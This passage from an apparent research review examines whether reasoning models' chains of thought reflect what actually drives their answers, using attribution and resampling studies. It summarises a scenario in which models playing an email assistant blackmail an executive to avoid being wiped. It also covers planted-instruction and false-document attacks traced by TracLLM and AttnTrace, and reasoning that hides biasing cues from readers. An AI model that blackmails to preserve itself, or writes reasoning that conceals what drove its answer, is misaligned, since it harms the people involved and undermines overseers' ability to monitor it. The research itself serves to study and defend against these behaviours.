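Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Theater* that the difficulty of the question matters most to how early a model settles on its answer. In DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they compared three ways of predicting the final answer partway through the reasoning: applying a classifier to the model's internal values, forcing the model to answer early, and having a second model predict the answer from only the text so far. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the first two methods could predict the answer almost from the start, well before the second model could predict it from the text. On the harder GPQA Diamond, the three methods improved at more similar rates. Stopping early saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. Larger models also settled earlier on MMLU, which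 agrees with what Lanham and colleagues found in 2023.

Scalena and colleagues think that the model family matters more than difficulty. They dropped questions that a model could answer without reasoning, which removed many of the easy ones and may explain the disagreement. Boppana and colleagues' own figures also differ between models. They measured how much faster predictions improved during the reasoning for a classifier reading the model's internal state than for a reader of the text, so zero means the text kept pace with the internal state. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, but 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS-120B, so difficulty mattered much less for the second model.

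The two studies also report findings about backtracking that seem to conflict but can both be true. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking almost exclusively in responses where the model's internal confidence shifted a lot, and took it as a sign of real uncertainty. Scalena and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the commitment point as before it. The first finding compares whole responses. When Boppana and colleagues checked whether individual instances of backtracking coincided with a shift in confidence, they got inconsistent results. Backtracking suggests that the model found the question hard, but a reader can't infer from a particular "wait" that the model is still undecided.

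### Whether the answer depends on the stated steps

Like Lanham and colleagues, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, they took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. If the new answer was wrong, they counted the error as carried through. The table gives the share of errors that carried through, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets as a measure of difficulty.

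| Test | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

In Gemma and Llama, which are not reasoning models, errors carried through much more often on harder tests. The type of error explains little of this difference, since the same type, wrong numbers, carried through in 3.9% of Gemma's GSM8K runs and 64.5% of its runs on harder multi-step arithmetic. The DeepSeek model, which learned to reason from a larger reasoning model, ignored or corrected most errors on every test.

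Counting every wrong answer probably exaggerates the trend, because a model near the limit of its ability may go wrong after any disruption. When human annotators checked a random sample, they found that errors carried through in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They still found the same trend across benchmarks, with 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K.

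Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, got a different result. They had two small Qwen3 models follow chains of two to six lookups among invented names and write down each intermediate name as a step. They also ran the models with one fact changed, then copied the internal values at the altered step into the original run to see whether the answer changed to the one that step implied. In Qwen3-4B, it did in 76.9% of cases, with little variation by the number of lookups. In Qwen3-1.7B, the share fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six, so the weaker model's steps mattered less on harder problems.

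Different scoring rules explain part of the disagreement. Jia and Mu count any wrong answer, and wrong answers become more common as tasks get harder. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count only the exact answer they predicted, which a weak model is less likely to reach when the task needs more lookups. But answers that changed to something else made up at most 19% of cases, too few to explain the whole fall in the weaker model's rate. Changing internal values instead of text does not explain the disagreement either. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the text of the same steps, the weaker model's rate was only 9 to 19 points higher across the range, so it must have fallen too. The weaker model also produced only 120 usable runs out of 250, so its results for the longest chains may rest on a small and unusual selection.

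Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text of the reasoning overstates how much answers depend on the stated steps. Text edits changed 88.2% of Qwen3-4B's answers as predicted, while changes to internal values did so for 76.9%. Some of that gap may come from their method, because even copying in the internal values of the changed fact in the prompt changed the answer as predicted in only 83% of cases.

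A step's influence on the answer may also depend on its position. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted a step, deleted the steps after it and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model, and report that influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through and then fades. But the nine peaks in their detailed results lie between 63% and 100% of the way through, and only three fall in the reported range. In two cases the last step had the most influence, so there was no fading. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that a small effect may mean only that the earlier steps were already enough.

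In Jia and Mu's experiments, influence on the answer declined from the start of the reasoning. Errors a quarter of the way through carried into the answer 33.5% of the time, and errors three quarters of the way through did so 22.5% of the time. Differences in method largely explain why these results differ from Ye and colleagues'. Ye and colleagues read off the answer immediately, so a late error is right next to the answer and easy for the model to copy. Jia and Mu let the model go on writing, which gives an early error more steps to spread through. Ye and colleagues' method is closer to measuring an error's direct effect, and Jia and Mu's is closer to measuring its total effect.

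### What late text can still do

Text after the commitment point did not cause the answer on that run, but it may still describe the cause correctly. If the bank's model settles on a refusal and then writes that the missed payments were decisive, that statement is true if the missed payments did cause the refusal. Lanham and colleagues also say that reasoning written after the conclusion can be faithful. It can also be a justification for an answer that the model reached some other way. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an open-weight model whose reasoning was often sound and even mentioned the critical fact, but whose answer did not reflect it. Where a stated cause appears in the text doesn't show whether it is the real one, so someone has to test it.

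A late check that finds no error can still be useful, because it might have caught a mistake on another run. But it leaves the answer unchanged, so it is classed as redundant under early answering. In the 66666 problem, a check corrected the answer. If it had confirmed the answer instead, it would have counted as text written after the answer was settled.

Reasoning written after the answer is settled may also shape what the model does next. Scalena and colleagues mention follow-up turns as one possible use, but they did not test agents. Datta and colleagues tested tool choice, but each task consisted only of choosing a single tool. An agent that has settled on its first action could use the rest of its reasoning to plan the second, and neither study would detect this.

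The text before the commitment point doesn't have to be faithful either. In Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiment, the reasoning was necessary but almost never revealed the influence of the patient's sex. Jia and Mu similarly say that their test measures whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

The sentence at the commitment point may not be decisive either. Forced answers can fail to reveal an earlier step that made the answer likely, as they did with the change of approach in the 66666 problem. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) similarly suggests that cutting the text just before the jump had less effect than expected because the model could work out the same answer again from what remained. An auditor who wants to know what determined the loan decision can therefore set aside most of the text after the commitment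 point, but still has to resample the sentences that lead up to it.

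## How does attribution help people find errors and judge when to trust an answer?

When a model gives a wrong answer, its developer needs to know what to change. Attribution can narrow the possible causes to a few passages in the prompt or a few steps in the reasoning, and the developer can then rerun the model without them to see whether they caused the error. Attribution helps users less, because they can't change the system and only want to know whether to rely on the answer.

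### A constraint the model ignored or misread

Suppose an online shop uses a reasoning model to answer refund requests. Its instructions include "Offer an exchange before refusing a refund", but the model refuses a refund without offering one. If the attribution method keeps the sign of its scores, the instruction's score suggests what went wrong:

| Score of the instruction for the refusal | Likely explanation | What the developer changes |
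|---|---|---|
| Near zero | The model ignored the instruction | Moves it closer to the request or shortens the rest of the prompt |
| Negative | The instruction made the refusal less likely, but something else outweighed it | Finds the passage with the highest positive score and resolves the conflict |
| Positive | The model misread the instruction as a reason to refuse | Rewords it |

These explanations are only possibilities to check. The score may also be near zero because the prompt or the reasoning repeats the instruction, so removing one copy changes little. FlashTrace and CAGE don't report negative scores, so they can't identify the negative case.

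Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a method that keeps the sign. It deletes random sets of sentences from the context, measures the probability $p$ that the model still writes the statement in question, and fits a score $w_i$ to each sentence $s_i$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i\,[s_i \text{ present}]$$

For example, a score of 4 could mean that removing the sentence lowers the probability from 88% to 12%. The fitting procedure pushes most scores to zero, which works because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough to score 98 sentences.

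Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish attribution scores from citations, which point to text that supports a statement. When a model misreads a passage, there may be no supporting text to cite, but the misread passage should still score highly. When a statement comes from the model's training, no passage should score highly, and the developer can check whether the right document was missing from the prompt. The paper's experiments test other uses of the scores, so it's unclear how reliably they would reveal a misreading.

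### A refund refused because of an old policy

Suppose a customer asks the same shop to take back a kettle 24 days after delivery. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, but the search system that fetches documents for the model has also found a paragraph from an old policy, which allowed 14. The model reads 40 passages and replies that the returns period has ended.

The developer scores every passage for its influence on the refusal. The old paragraph gets 0.52, the order record with the delivery date gets 0.23, and no other passage gets more than 0.06. The developer then deletes the old paragraph and runs the model 100 times, generating new reasoning each time. For comparison, the developer runs it 100 times with the full prompt and 100 times with an unrelated paragraph of the same length deleted instead. The second comparison is needed because almost any change to a prompt can alter an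 answer.

| What the model reads | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| All 40 passages | 88 |
| All except the old returns paragraph | 9 |
| All except an unrelated paragraph about gift wrapping | 86 |

Two sets of 100 runs rarely differ by more than 14 refusals by chance alone, so the old paragraph must have caused most of the refusals. It influenced at least 90% of them, or (88 − 9) / 88, according to the formula that Bürger and colleagues applied to thyroid diagnoses.

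The ranking could not have established this, because it might have looked the same if there had still been 85 refusals after the deletion. The old paragraph could score highly because the model quotes its 14-day limit, even if the model would still refuse without it because of a second copy of the paragraph or a rule about used kettles. The rerun shows what the model does without the passage, which the developer needs to know before changing anything. If the refusals had continued, the developer would have deleted the next passage as well and run the model again.

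To fix the problem, the developer removes the old policy from the document store and makes the search system fetch only current versions. The developer should then test requests that the model should refuse, such as one made 45 days after delivery. If the model approves them, the search system may be failing to fetch the current policy, and the old paragraph may have been the only text that set any limit.

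### Finding planted text in a long context

Researchers have tested this kind of search by planting text that leads a model to a known wrong answer, so they know which passages an attribution method should find. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches in rounds. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it scores ten groups of 20, keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats until every group is a single passage, which takes about six rounds.

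*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) uses attention weights instead. It averages only the five highest token weights in each passage, because the rest mostly add noise. When several passages push the model towards the same answer, its attention spreads across them and none stands out. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages.

The table compares these methods with ContextCite and with AT2, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, which learns how much to rely on each attention head. It also includes a very simple method that gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely the wrong answer is. In one test, the researchers planted a malicious instruction five times in texts averaging 11,214 words. In the other, they planted five false documents for each question in a database of over five million texts, and the model read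 the 50 texts that a search returned. Each method selected five passages, and precision is the share of these that were planted. The model was Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Planted instructions: precision | Time per answer | False documents: precision | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT2 | 87% | 3 s | 66% | 2 s |
| ContextCite | 72% | 411 s | 74% | 170 s |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 s | 80% | 135 s |
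| AttnTrace | 99% | 22 s | 95% | 8 s |
| One passage at a time | 94% | 4 s | 77% | 2 s |

AttnTrace is the most precise in both tests and much faster than TracLLM. The comparison is a little unfair to ContextCite, which ran with 500 deletions instead of its usual 64 so that it would take about as long as TracLLM. In ContextCite's own paper, planted instructions ranked first more than 95% of the time. That test is easier because the method needs to get only the top passage right, not all five.

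The simple method finds planted instructions as well as TracLLM does, in about a hundredth of the time. It does as well because each copy of the instruction is enough on its own to produce the wrong answer. It fails when the answer needs two passages together. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" together show that Alice is taller than Charlie, but neither shows it alone. When Wang and colleagues planted pairs of instructions that worked only together, the simple method found 14% of them and TracLLM found 95%.

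Removing one passage at a time, by contrast, can miss passages that have copies. In a test with five copies of a planted instruction, its precision was only 17%, because the other four remained after each deletion. A shop with several copies of an old policy would have the same problem. TracLLM can deal with this by removing the top five passages, checking whether the answer has changed and searching again if it hasn't. With ten planted instructions, it needed an average of 2.11 searches.

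These tests are probably easier than ordinary debugging. The planted text usually contains the wrong answer almost word for word, so simply comparing the answer with each passage by meaning reached 72% precision. An outdated policy paragraph is harder to spot because it looks much like the current one.

Rerunning a model without the passages that attribution scores highest provides stronger evidence than the precision figures. Wang and colleagues used AttnTrace on answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 by giving Llama-3.1-8B the same context and answer and using its attention weights to score the passages. With three planted instructions in the context, GPT-5 gave the planted wrong answer in 60% of cases and R1 in 62%. After the five highest-scoring passages were removed, both rates fell to 0%. Llama's attention can't show what GPT-5 relied on, but the rerun shows that removing those passages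 stopped GPT-5 from giving the planted answer.

In a well-known failure, Google's search summary suggested adding glue to pizza sauce when asked why cheese slides off pizza. Wang and colleagues collected 303 comments from the Reddit discussion that the answer drew on, and TracLLM put a joke comment recommending glue at the top of its ranking. They used Llama-3.1-8B instead of Google's model, so the ranking is a very plausible lead but doesn't confirm what Google's system would have written without the comment.

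Asking the model to cite its sources takes less computation, but it's a poor way to investigate an attack. In the table's second test, GPT-4o's citations had a precision of 88% on the false documents, compared with 80% for TracLLM. GPT-4o's precision fell to 55% when the false documents also told it not to cite them.

Once developers have found the planted text, they can remove it and restrict who may add documents to the store. The ranking can also improve software that detects malicious instructions. One detector, DataSentinel, flagged every long text as malicious, including harmless ones. When it checked only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it wrongly flagged 6% of harmless texts and missed 0% to 21% of attacks, depending on the type of attack.

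Another possible change is to keep only the highest-scoring passages and have the model answer again. This improved Llama-3-8B's answers on two sets of questions in the ContextCite paper, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues report similar gains with AT2 on one of them. The contexts in these tests contained a lot of irrelevant material. In the refund case, the same approach would probably backfire. It would keep the old policy, which led to the first answer, and might remove the current one, which counted against the refusal.

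### An early error that later steps inherit

Suppose the shop has removed its old policy, but the model refuses another refund. The customer received a lamp on 28 January and asked to return it on 20 February, 23 days later. Early in its reasoning, the model writes that 33 days have passed. It then writes that this is over the 30-day limit, checks for exceptions, and refuses the refund.

An attribution for the refusal will probably give the highest score to the sentence just before it. To find the sentence with the wrong number, the developer has to trace back through the reasoning, using a method that scores how much earlier steps influence later ones. Finding that sentence doesn't prove that the error caused the refusal, because models sometimes ignore mistakes in their reasoning, as they did in Jia and Mu's experiments. Barez and colleagues describe reasoning that gives a triangle's longest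 side as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment.

The developer can check by changing 33 to 23, deleting everything after that sentence and letting the model continue 100 times. If refusals fall from 91 with the wrong number to 6 with the right one, the later steps depended on the error. The developer should also rerun the model from just before the sentence. If only 12 of those runs end in refusal, the miscount was a chance error. If 85 do, the model probably miscounts nearly every time, and running it again won't help. A better fix then is to calculate the number of days with ordinary software and put the result in the prompt.

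In the second case, the sentence would also score low on measures that compare it with what the model would otherwise have written, because the model would usually have made the same mistake. A developer who looked only at those measures might overlook the sentence.

Long reasoning often seems to go wrong through many small shifts, which correcting a single step would not undo. Du and colleagues tracked how likely Qwen3-1.7B was to reach its eventual answer as it reasoned. When it used long reasoning and got the answer wrong, that probability climbed gradually in 59% of responses. In 24%, a single step accounted for at least half of the climb, and in 12.4% the wrong answer was already likely from the start. Without long reasoning, the probability climbed suddenly in about half of the wrong responses. These figures come from one small model on mathematics problems.

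### Tracing code back to the request

A developer may also want to know which requirement led a model to write a piece of code. If the code mishandles negative numbers, attribution could point to an ambiguous sentence in the request or a misleading function name, which the developer could change before generating the code again.

Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace on Aider, a set of 133 Python exercises, each with a task description and a file of unfinished functions. Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions, and FlashTrace traced the code back to the description and the unfinished functions. The model's output in this test was code rather than reasoning.

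FlashTrace had a RISE score of 0.013, where lower is better. Information Flow Routes scored 0.710 when it explained only the last line of code and 0.707 when it averaged over individual tokens.

This gap is suspiciously large, since the two methods' scores were close on MorehopQA. A possible explanation is that the tests measured the probability of different pieces of text. The last line of a program is often easy to predict from the lines above it, even with most of the request missing, but the probability of the whole program drops quickly after almost any deletion. The paper doesn't give enough detail to check this.

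The test also doesn't show that FlashTrace can find bugs. Pan and colleagues evaluated it only on correct answers because they thought the reasoning behind wrong ones was probably flawed and would add noise. That makes sense for comparing attribution methods, but a developer needs to explain the wrong answers.

### When trust is warranted

Warranted trust means relying on a model's answers when they are likely to be right and not otherwise. An explanation that makes people trust every answer more doesn't achieve this. Suppose users accept 70% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and showing them attributions raises these figures to 85% and 55%. They now trust the model more but are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

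Attribution could help people judge whether to trust an answer by showing them what to check. A customer service agent who wants to verify a refusal can read the two passages that mattered instead of all 40. If neither supports the answer, the agent has a reason to doubt it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this idea with a language model as the checker. Llama-3-8B answered 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, then judged whether each of its answers was correct. It separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better when it saw only the sentences ContextCite ranked highest than when it saw the whole context. The experiment didn't compare these sentences with a short selection made another way, such as by an ordinary search, so some of the benefit may come from having less to read.

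Wang and colleagues argue that tracing an answer to its sources increases users' trust. Their evidence is that GPT-4o-mini judged the passage TracLLM ranked highest to support the answer in 77% of cases. In the other 23%, the answer may have been wrong, the model that gave it may have used knowledge from its training, or TracLLM may have picked the wrong passage. Neither this experiment nor the one with ContextCite measured whether attributions improve people's decisions.

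Support from a passage is also not enough when the passage is wrong. The old policy fully supports refusing the refund for the kettle, and a false document planted by an attacker supports the attacker's answer. An agent who checks only whether the top passage matches the answer would become more confident in a mistake. Attribution helps only if the agent also checks whether the source is current and reliable.

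### Judging the steps by reading them

Many people decide whether to trust an answer by reading the reasoning for steps that seem decisive. Language models are poor at picking out decisive steps without special training, so Du and colleagues also trained four models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on results measured by rerunning the original model.

The trained models were much better at identifying consequential steps when the final answer was wrong than when it was right. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55% to 72% were consequential when the answer was wrong, compared with 8% to 29% when it was right. If steps were picked at random, about 2% would be consequential.

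This result is somewhat encouraging for debugging, where the developer already knows the answer is wrong. But the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to find and explains little. The result is less useful for deciding whether to trust an answer, because the reader doesn't yet know whether it is right. The study also used only language models as judges, so it doesn't show how well people would do.

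### Checking the work without explaining it

Barez and colleagues argue that readable reasoning is not an explanation. They would call reasoning faithful only if it meets three conditions:

- its steps are sound
- the answer depends on them, so that reversing a step would change the answer
- it leaves out nothing relevant that influenced the answer.

Written reasoning can fail any of these tests and still be convincing. An estimated 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

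They also describe how unfaithful reasoning could mislead developers. Suppose a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a road sign, while the written reasoning states that there are no obstacles ahead. Developers who believe the text will look for a failure to detect the cyclist, when the fault is in the classification.

The main reply is that reasoning can help people check an answer even if it doesn't explain how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues accept this themselves, and list expert verification and debugging among the benefits of written reasoning. In one of their examples, a model finds the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres by calculating the third side as 13 and adding the three sides to get 30. A reader can check each step, and if every step is correct, the answer is right even if the model had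 memorized it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of answers. In the triangle problem, the written steps are enough to prove the answer, so a reader who has checked them doesn't need to know what influenced the model. The written reasoning in the bank's loan decision can't prove the answer, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a margin is too thin. Every sentence of it could be true even if the applicant's district had changed the decision. The kettle refund falls in between. The reasoning that 24 days is more than 14 is correct, but the agent still has to find out where the 14 came from, and attribution can help with that.

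## What can attribution show about whether stated reasons are the real ones?

Attribution can show which factors influenced an answer, and the text shows which factors the model gave as reasons. Comparing the two puts each factor into one of four cases:

| | The text gives it as a reason | The text does not give it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| It influenced the answer | Fits with faithful reasoning but doesn't prove it | Proves that the text left something out |
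| It did not influence the answer | Counts against this reason | Gives no cause for concern about this factor |

In the bank's loan decision, the missed payments and the district both influence the answer, but the reasoning mentions only the missed payments. If refusals had stayed at 90% whatever the applicant earned, income would be a stated reason with no influence. The table classifies each factor separately, so one chain of thought can be right about the missed payments and omit the district.

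Mentioning a factor that did influence the answer doesn't prove that a chain of thought is faithful. The text may misdescribe how that factor affected the answer, or leave out a bigger influence. Barez and colleagues point out that a model that usually acknowledges planted cues may still write other steps that have no effect on its answer, or omit other causes that matter.

The cue test starts from a known influence and looks for it in the text. *Position* (2026) describes a test that starts from the text instead. The test changes the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. This can expose a stated reason that made no difference, but it can't find influences that the reasoning leaves out. A failed check is evidence against the stated reason but doesn't disprove it, because a second factor may be enough on its own to produce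 the same answer.

Measurements of what the text states can also be inaccurate. Young scored the same responses with two methods and found acknowledgements in 69.7% with one and 82.6% with the other. When Zaman and Srivastava checked their automatic judge by hand, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it had detected only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated their main comparisons on responses that contained no cue words, and the findings held.

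### Proof about a group of runs

Suppose a model chooses B in 20 of 100 runs without a cue and in 60 of 100 runs with it. Of the 100 runs with the cue, 15 mention it. If the cue never turns a run away from B, then 20 of the 60 would have chosen B anyway, and the cue switched the other 40. At most 15 of those 40 mention the cue, so it switched at least 25 runs that don't mention it.

Nobody can tell which runs these are. If all 15 mentions come from runs that chose B, another 45 runs chose B without mentioning the cue, and the cue changed the answer in between 25 and 40 of them. For any one of the 45, the chance that the cue changed the answer is between 56% and 89%.

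The minimum would still be 25 silent switches if the cue had turned some runs away from B, because it must then have switched more than 40 towards B to reach 60. Sampling error matters more. With 100 runs on each side, chance alone could easily move the difference of 40 by 12 in either direction, so a cautious estimate would be at least 13 silent switches.

### A stated reason that barely mattered

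Macar and colleagues examined a reason that models do state. In a scenario from Lynch and colleagues (2025), the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that a new executive will wipe it at 5 pm, seven minutes after the session starts, and that he is hiding an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose him, after reasoning that includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." A reader would naturally conclude that the model used blackmail to survive.

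The researchers took 20 responses that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, and resampled 100 times from each sentence. GPT-4.1-mini labeled each sentence by function and sorted the outcomes into six levels, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. They then calculated each sentence's resilience, and its importance in runs where the sentence's idea never came back.

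Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models. The idea usually disappeared after one to four attempts to remove it. The sentences also barely affected the decision, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of the runs ended in blackmail, that would be a change of 2 to 4 percentage points. Plans that stressed survival were also labelled as self-preservation, which should have raised the category's score, so the low result is more convincing.

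Inserting self-preservation sentences into the reasoning also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. But when the researchers resampled until the model itself wrote a sentence expressing doubt or an ethical concern, for example, and then let it continue, blackmail became much rarer and in some cases stopped completely. Handwritten sentences with the same meaning, or sentences copied from other responses, had little effect. The method can therefore detect influence in this scenario, at least when the inserted text is something the model would plausibly write at that point.

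Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are justifications rather than causes. That seems right for the sentences, but it doesn't settle whether the threat of being wiped caused the blackmail. Even with "My primary goal is survival" deleted, the prompt on every run still contains the threat and tells the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Testing the motive would require comparing blackmail rates between this prompt and one in which nobody plans to wipe Alex. The researchers call their result a null finding from a single scenario, and accept that self-preservation might influence the model internally without depending on these sentences.

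### Moving the reasoning to a prompt without the cue

In their second experiment, Macar and colleagues studied the opposite case, where the text leaves out an influence. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model questions from MMLU, with and without a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and ran each version 100 times. They kept 40 questions where the remark raised the share of responses giving that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one response that gave the professor's answer without mentioning the professor.

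They then cut each response off after its first sentence, placed that sentence under the same question without the professor's remark, and let the model continue 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. Because the remark is gone, any extra tendency towards the professor's answer must come from the transplanted text.

The tendency usually grew gradually as the researchers transplanted more sentences, with no single sentence causing most of it. Without the cue, the model mostly continued the biased text instead of noticing an obvious flaw and turning back. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, was also 30% rarer when the professor's remark was in the prompt. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the cue slightly changes which facts the model recalls, how it presents them and whether it backtracks.

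The gradual rise is weaker evidence for this account than it looks. The researchers selected responses that ended in the professor's answer, so the chance of that answer had to climb to nearly 100% by the end, whatever made the model write each sentence. The chance might climb in much the same way when a model reaches the same wrong answer without any cue, and Du and colleagues found gradual climbs in most wrong answers that followed long reasoning. The experiment shows that the biased text is enough to lead the model to the professor's answer without the cue, and that the text's effect is spread over many sentences. The rarity of "Wait" is better evidence that the cue shaped the reasoning along the way.

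An experiment by Du and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They asked a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, whether people in 100 everyday disputes were in the wrong, with and without a cue suggesting that they were not. The model said they were not in the wrong in 37% of cases without the cue and 95% with it. At least one reasoning step substantially changed the chance of the final answer in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% with it. In the example they give, the answer was almost certain from the start and the steps added nothing.

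Du and colleagues' result shows that the cue made the answer predictable, but not whether the model picked its answer first and justified it afterwards or reached it through reasoning that the cue had biased. They left the cue in the prompt when they resampled, so each rerun could produce new reasoning biased in the same direction and reach the same answer. No particular step would then make much difference, even if the reasoning led to the answer. To tell the two accounts apart, one would have to move the reasoning to a prompt without the cue, as Macar and colleagues did.

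Whether a cue affects the answer directly or through the reasoning also depends on the type of cue. Zaman and Srivastava compared the two effects in responses that didn't mention the cue. When metadata gave the answer outright, most of the effect was usually direct. A subtler cue used black squares to mark the correct option in sample questions and the suggested option in the real one. Most of its effect usually went through the reasoning. With the professor's opinion, the balance varied between models and tasks.

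Qwen3-32B, the only reasoning model tested, behaved unusually with metadata cues. On average, the reasoning it wrote with the cue present made the suggested answer less likely once the cue was removed. A reader of that reasoning would therefore have been badly misled about what produced the answer.

### Names on a résumé

The third experiment in *Thought Branches* tests the influence of a candidate's name, which is already part of a job application and doesn't have to be added by researchers. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level job in information technology. They changed only the name on each résumé, using four that were stereotypically those of a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man. They chose eight résumés on which the model was undecided, recommending an interview 46% of the time on average.

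For each résumé and name they generated 500 responses, and resampled once from every sentence. A single rerun says little about one sentence, but many responses contain nearly the same sentences. The researchers replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 groups by meaning, and averaged within each group. If $C$ is a group of similar sentences, its effect is

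$$\text{effect}(C) = \text{average of } \big[P(\text{yes after the sentence}) - P(\text{yes before it})\big]$$

A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate, not hire them, raised the chance of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points. For one résumé, the remark that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points, perhaps because the job didn't call for languages. Macar and colleagues also report that remarks about overqualification were among the most damaging, but their detailed results are mixed. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance by 2.7 points for one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it slightly for four others. The model may often write the second remark just before it dismisses the objection.

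The researchers then compared the Black woman with the White man, the pair whose interview rates differ most. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often for the Black woman, while sentences that counted against an interview tended to appear more often for the White man. The correlation between a sentence's effect and how much more often it appeared for her was 0.25, which is modest but unlikely to be chance. The model almost never mentions ethnicity or gender as a reason.

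The researchers used a regression to estimate how much of the names' effect this explains. They measured how much of the difference in decisions between the two names remained after accounting for which of 16 kinds of sentence appeared in each response. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference, and their contribution was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. If one candidate got an interview 10 percentage points more often than the other, about 8 of those points would have come from differences in the written reasoning.

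That 77.5% is probably less reliable than the resampling results, because the regression uses only patterns in finished responses. Macar and colleagues give the example of "Therefore, the answer is no", which accompanies a no 99% of the time but has almost no effect on the answer, because the answer is already settled by then. If any of the 16 kinds of sentence include such conclusions, they would seem to carry the name's influence even if it had reached the answer another way. Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiment, which held the reasoning fixed, is better evidence that an unmentioned influence can act mostly through the text.

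Someone who reads one of these responses may find nothing wrong with it, because the candidate does have relevant skills, the job is mid-level, and some of these considerations do affect the decision. The bias lies in how often each consideration comes up, which is visible only across many responses. To find it, an employer has to swap the names and compare interview rates. Attribution to sentences can then show how the name affected the decision, and might suggest a remedy, such as clearer instructions on how to treat candidates who seem overqualified.

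Names also differ from cues that a model has to work out. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with cues hidden in multiplications, logic puzzles and similar tasks. The rate at which models followed a cue without mentioning it never exceeded 0.30 for any model and type of cue, even where a model could have decoded the cue without writing anything. These low rates are encouraging for anyone looking for deliberate schemes, but a name needs no decoding, so the model has no calculation to write down.

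### Whether incomplete reasoning is unfaithful

In these experiments, the written reasoning helps produce the answer but doesn't fully describe how the model reached it. Researchers disagree about whether to call this unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava call it incomplete instead, because written reasoning compresses the computation behind it. They consider the cue test a useful measure of whether models report a known influence, but they distinguish this from faithfulness.

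Barez and colleagues say that faithful reasoning must be complete, meaning that it includes the critical causes of the answer but not necessarily every internal computation. They call reasoning causal if its steps measurably affect the answer, which they consider better than having no effect but not enough to make reasoning faithful. They accept that the cue test can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

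A third definition shows how much depends on the exact wording. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, want influence to travel from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer, with no shortcut. With $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the reasoning and $A$ for the answer, they set three requirements:

- sufficiency: someone who has the reasoning can predict the answer, so the uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low
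- completeness: someone who has the reasoning learns almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$
- necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Jia and colleagues note that reasoning can be necessary and still omit information that matters. But their completeness formula detects only influence that bypasses the text. Suppose a candidate's name affects the answer only by making the model more likely to write "too senior" in its reasoning. Once we know that the model wrote "too senior", knowing the name doesn't help us predict the answer, so the reasoning counts as complete. Barez and colleagues would call the same reasoning incomplete if the name was a critical cause, because the text never discloses it. Training a model to meet the formula could therefore remove influences that bypass the text without removing undisclosed influences on what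 the model writes.

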